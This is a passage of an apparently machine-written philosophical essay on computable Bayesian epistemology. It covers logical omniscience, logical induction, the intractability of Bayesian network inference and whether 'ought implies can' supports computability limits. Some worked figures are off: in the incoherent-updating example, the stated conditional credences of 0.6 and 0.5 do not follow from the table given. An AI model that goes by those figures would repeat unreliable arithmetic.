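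Peano arithmetic can't refute any combination of the sentences the program keeps, because the credence in that combination would then be 0. The program would therefore settle every question of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser, shows that no program can do this.

It was known before 2026 that no computable distribution over sentences can be coherent. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) states this result, and Demski and Garrabrant derive it from Gödel's theorem in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Mercier and colleagues connect it to Putnam's requirements and show which assumptions make the probabilities undefinable and which make them only uncomputable.

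A diagonal argument like Putnam's shows that a computable agent can't be even almost omniscient. Suppose a program gave every theorem of Peano arithmetic a credence above 0.6 and every refutable sentence a credence below 0.4. Build a machine D that calculates the program's credence in the sentence "D outputs 0" to within 0.05. D outputs 1 if the result is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Peano arithmetic can prove what D outputs by following D's steps. If D outputs 0, the sentence is a theorem, so the calculated credence is above 0.55 and D should have output 1. If D outputs 1, the sentence is refutable, so the calculated credence is below 0.45 and D should have output 0. Both cases are contradictory, so any computable agent with credences in all the sentences of arithmetic will be seriously wrong about some sentence that the axioms settle.

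The result is weaker for an agent with credences in only finitely many sentences. For any finite list of sentences, a program could store a table of coherent credences. But no program can find such a table for every list it might be given.

### Smaller languages

In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed that an agent needs credences only in the sentences that matter for its current problem, and in their combinations using "and", "or" and "not". He treated the statement that a theory H entails evidence E as another simple sentence, so the agent can be unsure of it and learn it later.

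Garber wanted to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for it. Suppose a physicist is certain of the anomaly but unsure whether the theory is true and whether it entails the anomaly.

| | The theory entails the anomaly | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is true | 0.2 | 0.2 |
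| The theory is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Her credence in the theory is 0.4. When she works out that the theory entails the anomaly, Conditionalization raises her credence to 0.2/0.3, or 2/3, although she has observed nothing new.

Garber keeps all of Probabilism within the smaller language, and programs can comply because truth tables settle every logical question in it. But Skipper and Bjerring (2022), in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, repeat Ellery Eells's objection that even a small language contains tautologies too complicated for anyone to recognise. They add that people fall short of omniscience because their resources for reasoning are limited, and a smaller vocabulary does not represent that limit. This seems right, because Garber allows the physicist to be unsure what her theory entails but still requires the student with a 50-letter formula to be certain.

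### Possibilities an agent has not ruled out

Hacking instead enlarged the set of possibilities. Something logically impossible still counts as personally possible for someone who doesn't know that it is false. Hacking also restricted the betting argument for Probabilism, so that a sure loss shows that a person is irrational only if the bookmaker knows no more than the person does. Eells objected that this excuses too much, since people then count as rational as long as they haven't noticed their own incoherence, however obvious it is.

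Pettigrew develops Hacking's idea into a norm called Personal Probabilism. It requires an agent's credences to be a weighted average of the truth values in the possibilities she has not yet ruled out. The betting and accuracy arguments both support this norm. Each rests on the criticism that an agent has overlooked an alternative that is better in every possibility, and Pettigrew argues that this criticism is fair only if the possibilities are those the agent has not ruled out.

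In Pettigrew's example, an agent has credences in three sentences, A, B and C. The sentence C is "A or B", but she doesn't notice this at first.

| What she has learned | Combinations of truth values still open | What her credence in C must be |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 8 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | At least her credence in A and in B, and at most their sum |
| A and B cannot both be true | 3 | The sum of her credences in A and B |

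Suppose her credences in A, B and C are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which is permissible before she makes either discovery. If she keeps her credences in A and B, her credence in C must be between 0.5 and 0.9 after the first discovery. After the second it must be exactly 0.9, so the addition rule applies again once she has learned enough logic.

The agent had no prior credence in the claim that C is "A or B", so she can't conditionalize on it. Pettigrew therefore also allows agents to learn by ruling out possibilities directly. Given a list of the possibilities still open, a program can check whether credences in finitely many sentences obey Personal Probabilism.

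Sinan Dogramaci worries that norms like this one are empty, since any proposition might seem possibly false to someone. Pettigrew replies that the norms are demanding for anyone who has done the reasoning. A logic teacher who has derived a formula many times has ruled out the possibility that it is false, so if a mental lapse leaves her with credence 0.5 in it, she breaks the norm.

But Personal Probabilism doesn't specify which possibilities an agent ought to have ruled out. To determine this, Pettigrew uses a theorem of I. J. Good's about the value of information. Whether ignorance is irrational then depends on whether further thought would be worth the effort. Pettigrew still holds that logical omniscience is required of ideal agents with no limits on computing, processing or storage. Such agents would have to be more powerful than a Turing machine with unlimited time and memory, which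 will eventually find a proof of any given theorem but will never have found them all.

### Inferences within reach

Skipper and Bjerring show that a natural compromise, requiring agents to respect only obvious inferences, still requires full omniscience. Every long proof is a chain of obvious steps. If each possibility that an agent considers must contain the obvious consequences of whatever it contains, then a possibility that contains the proof's premises must also contain the first step, then the second, and so on to the end.

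At the end of their paper, Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that an agent's credence in B, given A and "A implies B", be 1. This suggestion may face the same difficulty. An agent who is certain of the axioms and meets this requirement for every A and B is certain of every theorem, because one can write any proof in arithmetic as a series of such steps. The suggestion is more promising if it concerns what the agent can conclude next, rather than the credences it already has.

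Skipper and Bjerring develop a theory of this second kind. They represent an agent's resources by the number n of inference steps she can perform. The theory puts no logical constraints on her present credences, only on the credences she can reach. If she is 70% confident of A and B follows from A in at most n steps, she can become at least 70% confident of B by reasoning for at most n steps. She can also become certain of any tautology provable in at most n steps. A program can check what she can reach if the inference rules are simple ones for "and", "or" and "not".

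The theory has to change the definition of conditional credence. In an illogical possibility, A and B may each be true while "A and B" is not, so dividing the credence in "A and B" by the credence in B no longer makes sense. Skipper and Bjerring instead define the credence in A given B as the total probability of the possibilities in which A and B are each true, divided by the total probability of those in which B is true. Bayes' theorem still holds under this definition.

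Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the theory describes what agents can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that nobody should draw every inference they can, because this would fill the mind with trivialities. That is true, but their reply leaves very little of Probabilism as a norm. Someone who is 90% confident of rain and 10% confident of rain or snow could correct this incoherence in one step, yet the theory never requires her to do so.

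### Logical induction

A computable agent could also start with incoherent credences and conditionalize on each theorem as someone proves it. Demski and Garrabrant explain that this works badly because no computable prior is consistent with all the theorems. The agent therefore starts without a correct hypothesis, and its credences swing wildly as the proofs come in.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a different method, called logical induction. The agent writes a new table of credences every day, while a separate process slowly produces proofs. Each table gives credences, written as fractions, for finitely many sentences. The credences act as prices. If the agent's credence in a sentence is 0.5, anyone may buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true.

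A trader is a strategy for placing orders each day, and a program must be able to compute the order for day n in time polynomial in n. The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, so one calculates it for every assignment of truth values that the proofs so far have not ruled out. The trader exploits the agent if, over time, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy a share every day and gain 50 cents on each. The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

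Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such a sequence of tables. The program combines more and more traders into one, then looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. Such prices exist because traders' orders must change continuously with the prices. If orders could jump, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents would have no stable price, because traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more.

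This condition alone implies that each credence converges to a limit, since a trader could otherwise profit for ever by buying low and selling high. It also implies that the limits obey the addition rule and that the limit for every theorem is 1. The agent also learns patterns before it can verify them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. As n grows, the agent's credence on day n that the program's nth output is one of these numbers approaches 1, even if running the program would take far longer than n days. Similarly, if no fast method can predict the digits of π, the agent's credence that a remote digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

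Under logical induction, the agent's credences satisfy all of Probabilism in the limit, but they need not be coherent on a given day. Each day's credences are computable, but the theorem that rules out a computable coherent prior implies that their limit is not. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that the agent can't satisfy a version of Gaifman's condition either. They also describe their algorithm as impractical and its convergence bounds as poor, so Mercier and colleagues' complaint about limits without a known error applies here too. Still, the daily credences are more useful than the provisional guesses in the earlier construction, which are always 0 or 1 and ignore patterns.

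The traders also improve on Hacking's bookmaker. They are limited, but they can catch obvious mistakes that the agent misses, so the agent can't escape criticism indefinitely by overlooking them. The criticism may come very late, however, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. An agent could give "1 + 1 = 2" a credence of 0 for a million days and still satisfy the condition. As a norm, logical induction therefore constrains how an agent learns over an infinite future but allows any credences today.

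### What computability leaves undecided

If "ought" implies "can", the impossibility theorem frees an agent from the duty to have coherent credences in all the sentences of arithmetic. Giving a remote digit of π a 10% chance of being 7 and giving "1 + 1 = 2" a credence of 0.5 both violate Probabilism, but the theorem doesn't explain why only the second seems unreasonable.

Requiring credences to be computable therefore makes the problem of logical omniscience harder to avoid, since even an agent with unlimited time and memory needs some way to be reasonably unsure of theorems and to learn them gradually. Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know how to define a computable probability function that learns logic in this way. Personal Probabilism provides part of a theory for what an agent has already worked out, and logical induction provides part of one for the long run.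 A fuller theory would also have to specify which calculations are worth doing, and so whether Savage's bettor should compute the digit or guess.

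## Whether Turing computability is the right limit to impose

A norm that a Turing machine with unlimited time and memory can satisfy may still be far beyond any person. Under tournament rules every game of chess eventually ends, so a program could search all possible games and play perfectly. Requiring norms to be computable therefore doesn't rule out a norm that demands perfect chess. Ernst Zermelo's theorem implies that either one player can force a win or both can force a draw. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concludes that two ideal players who cared only about winning would agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move.

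Credences can become unmanageable just as quickly. Suppose a doctor has credences about 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient. Her credences in the separate facts do not determine her credences in their combinations, so she needs a number for each of the 2³⁰ complete combinations except the last, which is fixed because the total must be 1. That makes 1,073,741,823 numbers, which would take about 34 years to specify at one a second. With 50 facts, the textbook's example, she would need more than a quadrillion.

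A Turing machine can store either table. A person might manage with a much smaller one by assuming that most facts don't depend directly on each other. In the textbook's example, warm weather makes it more likely that a window is open and that there are people in the street. But once we know whether it is warm, learning whether the window is open doesn't change how likely it is that there are people in the street. We then need only five numbers for the three facts, instead of seven. If the doctor can order her 30 facts so that each depends directly on at most three earlier ones, 240 numbers are enough. A Bayesian network stores credences in this way. It has a small table of probabilities for each variable, and arrows to that variable from the ones it directly depends on.

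### Calculating with a compact prior

A prior that fits on a few pages may still be too hard to use. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins 2013) explains two results about how long it takes to calculate a conditional probability from a Bayesian network. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation is NP-hard, which means that a fast program for it would give a fast program for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means in polynomial time: the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that no fast program for NP-hard problems exists, but nobody has proved it.

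The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its letters makes it true. We can turn the formula into a network by tossing a fair coin for each letter and adding a variable for each "and", "or" and "not". The last variable, F, is true exactly when the formula is true. If the formula has 30 letters and only one assignment makes it true, F has probability 1/2³⁰, whereas if no assignment does, F has probability 0. A program that computes exact probabilities quickly could therefore also quickly decide whether any formula is satisfiable.

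Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard too. A small change to the network shows why even a crude estimate can be hard to get. Let R be the event that 60 additional coins all land heads, and suppose the agent learns that F or R is true. If the formula is satisfiable, F is at least 2³⁰ times as probable as R, so the credence in F should be almost exactly 1. If the formula is not satisfiable, the credence in F should be 0, so even an estimate that is off by as much as 0.4 would show whether the formula is satisfiable. The agent could simulate the coins and keep the cases that match its evidence, but it might need a billion simulations to get a single match.

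Cognitive scientists who model people as Bayesians often reply that the brain only approximates the calculations. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue that this does not solve the problem. They consider the task of finding the most probable explanation of some observations, which means deciding which of a set of hypotheses are true. This task is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest. For any fixed level between 0 and 1, finding an explanation whose probability reaches that level is also NP-hard.

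Approximation programs nevertheless often run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that they do so only on inputs for which the problem itself is easier. Exact calculation is fast, for example, if the network is close enough in shape to a tree, with few loops. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, found that the problem is also easier if the network contains no extreme probabilities. The network for F does contain them, because the coins completely determine whether the formula is true.

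The difficulty can arise even with few hypotheses and options. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu 2026) studies an agent who knows what process produces a signal but has no table of how likely each signal is in each state of the world. For instance, an investor might know how a company keeps its accounts and how the auditors check them, but not how probable a given report would be if the company were failing. On a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast program always makes the best choice after seeing the signal, unless one action is best in every state.

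Letting the agent settle for a good choice instead of the best one makes the problem very little easier. Suppose taking an umbrella is worth 8 if it rains and 6 if it does not, while leaving it is worth 1 if it rains and 10 if it does not. An agent that always takes the umbrella gets at least 60% of the best available expected value, whatever the signal. Liu's theorem implies that no fast deterministic program can guarantee 61% after every signal, unless all problems in the class NP have fast programs. This holds even for processes that can produce only two signals. But if there are few possible signals and the agent needs to do well only on average, it can simulate the process many times and act on the results. It may then choose badly after a very rare signal, but rare signals have little effect on the average.

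### Counting the cost of thought

Thorstad would expect results like these to affect what people ought to believe. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, the agent's utility function includes a penalty for using cognitive resources (*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, 2026). *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) adds that such an agent should use a heuristic when further calculation would yield little information relative to the resources required.

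*Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to derive a rule for changing credences. Its agent tries to approximate the credences that Bayes' rule recommends, but incurs a penalty λ for each unit of change in its beliefs. The best policy is to raise the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis to the power 1/(1 + λ) before multiplying by the prior. This is Bayes' rule when λ is 0, and a larger λ makes the agent respond less to evidence.

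They compared the rule with experiments in which people see chips drawn from one of two bags and say which bag they think it is. Averaged over the studies, people gave the evidence a weight of 0.47 and their previous credences a weight of 0.90, where Bayes' rule gives both a weight of 1. Suppose two equally likely bags are 70% red and 30% red. After one red chip, Bayes' rule gives the mostly red bag a credence of 0.70, while a weight of 0.47 on the evidence gives it about 0.60. The model explains why people respond too little to evidence, but it predicts a weight of exactly 1 on previous credences, not the observed 0.90.

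The formula is also no easier to calculate than Bayes' rule, since it uses the same prior and the same probabilities for the evidence. It may describe the outcome of limited thinking, but it would not save effort for someone who lacks the resources to apply Bayes' rule. The value of λ can differ between people, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that it might fall as children grow up. Researchers can also add other limits. *More Than Irrational* (2025), for example, models agents with limited memory.

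Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, objects that resource-rational analysis addresses a different question from Bayesian epistemology. Bayesian epistemology concerns what to believe given the evidence, whereas the best use of limited resources depends on the agent's goals. Levy also doubts that minds approximate Bayes' rule in any demanding sense. On one theory, people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall by mentally simulating the outcome a few times. Physicists run enough simulations to reach the accuracy they need, but the tower data suggest that people run between three and seven.

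Estimating probabilities from a few simulations can produce incoherent credences. Suppose a tower has a 0.5 chance of falling and a 0.4 chance of falling with the red blocks in front. Someone who imagines the outcome three times for each question, and answers with the proportion of times the event happened, will rate the more specific event as more probable about a quarter of the time. Psychologists have found that people make this mistake about towers, though possibly for other reasons.

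Some researchers deny that heuristics are justified only by limits on time and computation. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) argues that when an agent is very unsure how precise its information is, further inference can make its beliefs worse, so it should stop early even if continuing would use no time or computation. If that is right, a theory of computational limits would explain only some of the cases in which people should depart from full Bayesian calculation.

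### A time limit for everyone

Scott Aaronson argues in an essay that questions about how fast an agent can compute are philosophical as well as practical. *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (van Rooij, 2018) recommends the essay. A computable Bayesian who agrees with Aaronson could replace "computable" with "computable in polynomial time". This limit is also the same for everyone, and it hardly depends on the model of computation, because standard models can simulate each other with only a polynomial slowdown.

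At least one of the program's main results would survive a move from Turing computability to polynomial time. If a prior's predictions can be computed in polynomial time, so can the stream constructed in Putnam's argument to defeat them, because computing its nth bit takes only n predictions. So no polynomial-time prior learns every polynomial-time stream. Unlike most results on the difficulty of Bayesian inference, this one doesn't depend on an assumption about satisfiability. The second step of Lopez-Wild's argument would no longer be a theorem if "no Turing machine can do this" were replaced by "no polynomial-time program can do this unless one exists for satisfiability".

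A polynomial limit is also a poor guide to what a particular agent can compute. With n = 30 variables, a program that takes n¹⁰ steps meets the limit but needs about 590 trillion steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps exceeds the limit but needs only about a billion. What the doctor can compute depends on how fast she thinks and how long she has.

It also matters which problems an agent has to solve. Inference is hard for networks in general but easy for trees, so an agent that meets only tree-like problems may be able to follow Bayes' rule exactly. Kwisthout and colleagues suggest looking for psychological or ecological reasons to assume such restrictions. But environments can change, and according to *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, heuristics that suit ordinary sources usually fail when someone has designed the information to look credible.

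A theorist can therefore impose a time limit without mentioning any individual's abilities, but can draw few conclusions about real people without considering those abilities. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, accepts this and studies how to form reasonably accurate beliefs when limits on information, computation or communication make perfect accuracy impossible. This approach seems a better guide to what a particular agent should do than a single limit for everyone, though it gives up Lopez-Wild's hope of a theory that never changes with context.

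### Agents who face only finitely many cases

Turing's limit may also fail to constrain real agents. Someone who received one bit of evidence every second for 80 years would see about 2.5 billion bits. Her credences about all strings of that length, written as fractions, would fit in a finite table. A program can store any finite table, so every such prior is computable. Putnam's argument still yields a string that the prior predicts badly, but this is true of any table and does not depend on computability.

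The halting problem also becomes solvable when it is restricted to finitely many machines. For example, some program prints a correct list of which of the first million Turing machines halt. In the example where an agent learns that a quantity is exactly 1/3, no program can compute the new credences to every requested precision. But for any fixed precision, some program prints a fraction that is close enough, so a person who never needs more than three decimal places could have the right credence to that precision.

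Computable Bayesians can reply that norms are rules, and that a rule covers cases nobody has met yet. Conditionalization, for example, specifies how an agent should respond to whatever it learns. Similarly, someone who knows how to multiply will work out only finitely many products in her life, but she has learned a method for multiplying any two numbers. A table that happens to contain the right answers is not a method, and the existence of a correct table does not help someone who has no way to find it.

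The reply is convincing where people are choosing a general method, as when a statistician recommends a procedure or a programmer writes software that must handle any model a user enters. It is weaker as a criticism or defence of one person's credences at one time. Finite tables also soon become too large for a finite agent to use, and Turing's limit does not restrict their size. The table for 300 yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

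### What "can" has to mean

The program's conclusions follow from "ought implies can" only if the principle applies to a rule as a whole. No computable prior learns every computable stream, but each computable stream has some computable prior that learns it, so the principle is still compatible with a duty to learn any particular computable stream.

Ordinary duties can conflict in a similar way. Suppose someone has promised to meet one friend in Paris and another in London, both at noon. She can keep either promise but not both. If she ought to keep each, and duties always combine, then she ought to keep both, which contradicts "ought implies can". Philosophers who accept the principle must either let one of the duties lapse or deny that duties always combine. Defenders of computable Bayesian epistemology face the same choice with infinitely many duties. Even the uncomputable credence after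 a reading of 1/3 fits this pattern, since a computer program could print any one of its digits but no program could print them all.

The program therefore needs a version of the principle on which agents ought to follow a general rule only if there is a single method by which they could follow it in every case. This is reasonable for rules that we expect people to learn or machines to carry out. It is less obvious for a norm that is only used to judge each belief separately.

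The principle may also excuse people from more than a computable Bayesian wants. In the textbook's example, someone is offered £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. A program can easily find them (181 and 457), but most people cannot do so in time. If inability removes a duty when the task is uncomputable, it should remove one here as well. Lopez-Wild can accept this, because the negative argument concerns only tasks that are beyond everyone. But then Turing computability is not the limit on what people ought to do. A positive norm, such as the claim that limited agents should have coherent and countably additive credences, would need a separate argument that they can comply.

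### Getting closer to an ideal

Carr's defence of ideal norms does not require that anyone be able to satisfy them. "Ought implies can" limits duties, but it does not limit evaluations such as calling a chess move a mistake when no player could have seen why. Similarly, we can call a set of credences less than fully rational without saying that the person who has them ought to have done better.

Critics reply that a standard everyone fails is useless. Defenders of the ideal compare it to an engineering specification. No lathe makes a perfect cylinder, but engineers can still tell which parts are closer to the specification, and the closer ones work better. Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* develops this idea for credences, arguing that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

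Staffel and Glauber De Bona proved part of this. If someone moves her incoherent credences directly towards the nearest coherent ones, on a suitable measure of distance, every step makes her more accurate whatever the truth is. For the agent with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, the nearest coherent credences are 0.725 and 0.275. Moving only halfway there still makes her more accurate, whether the proposition is true or false, and reduces her sure loss on a pair of £1 bets from 5p to 2.5p.

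This gives Carr an answer to Lopez-Wild's complaint that ideal epistemology cannot tell people how to improve. However, the guarantee covers only the direct path, and someone who is closer to coherence than another person is not always closer to the truth. Someone with credences of 0.2 in the proposition and 0.8 in its negation is coherent, but if the proposition is true, her inaccuracy is 1.28, while the incoherent agent's is only 0.1525.

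Learning causes a further problem. Boris Babic argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent more or less coherent depending on what she happens to observe. For example, suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in E, 0.5 in its negation, and the following credences in combinations of E with a hypothesis H.

| | E is true | E is false |
|---|---|---|
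| H is true | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| H is false | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The four credences add up to 1.05. If she learns that E is false and applies the ratio formula, her credences in H and its negation become 0.4 and 0.6, which are coherent. If she learns that E is true, they become 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1. It would be odd to call her more rational in the first case, since she followed the same rule in both cases and only her evidence differed.

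One response is to choose another way of updating. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that Conditionalization is not defined for agents who start out incoherent. They extend one of the betting arguments for Conditionalization to find a property that a good updating plan should have whether or not the agent starts out coherent.

Approximating coherence works well for credences in finitely many sentences built from letters with "and", "or" and "not", because a program can calculate their distance to the nearest coherent credences to any precision, though it may take a long time. No program can do this in general for the sentences of arithmetic. A credence of 0.5 in one sentence is coherent if the axioms leave the sentence undecided, but not if they prove or refute it, and no program can always tell which. An agent who cannot measure how far she is from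 coherence would get little help from it as a standard to approximate.

Solomonoff's universal prior raises the same difficulty. Sterkenburg argued that a method of approximating it is no longer universal if a program decides when to stop. If no program does, the method is not computable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* adds that different computable approximations do not always converge. So the advice to come as close as possible to the ideal is useful when reaching it just takes a lot of computation, but may give no direction when the ideal is uncomputable.

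### Whether the coding depends on context

The same agent, with the same credences in the same events, may or may not count as computable depending on how the events are encoded. For example, no program can calculate certain fair-lottery credences from endless membership lists, but those credences can be computable from a more informative code. Lopez-Wild, however, presents computability as a standard that never varies with context.

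Lopez-Wild restricts the choice to admissible representations, which must fit a topology on the events, and then defends the order topology partly by noting that mathematicians use it most often for ordered sets. That comes close to the reliance on convention that Carr criticises in bounded theories. Admissibility excludes eccentric codes once the topology is fixed, but it doesn't determine which topology suits a given agent.

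A better defence would start from how the agent gets its information. Someone who watches tickets being checked one by one receives a membership list, while someone who hears "the even numbers" receives a finite description. The right code is then a matter of fact, so the theory is not seriously context-sensitive in Carr's sense. It still depends on context, since two agents with equal computing power may be able to follow different norms. The same is true of Liu's results, where an agent with a table of probabilities for each signal could choose quickly, and the difficulty arises because Liu's agent knows only the process.

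The choice of code matters less when the objects are finite. If a program can translate between two ways of writing strings of observations, or sentences of arithmetic, then the same tasks are computable in both. Putnam's argument and the proof that no computable prior is certain of every theorem therefore apply to any agent whose notation a program can translate in this way. The lottery theorem applies only to agents that identify sets in a particular way. Lopez-Wild's claim that the results apply equally to the author, a computer and the author's dog holds for the first two results, but we can't apply the lottery theorem to the dog without an account of how a dog identifies sets of numbers.
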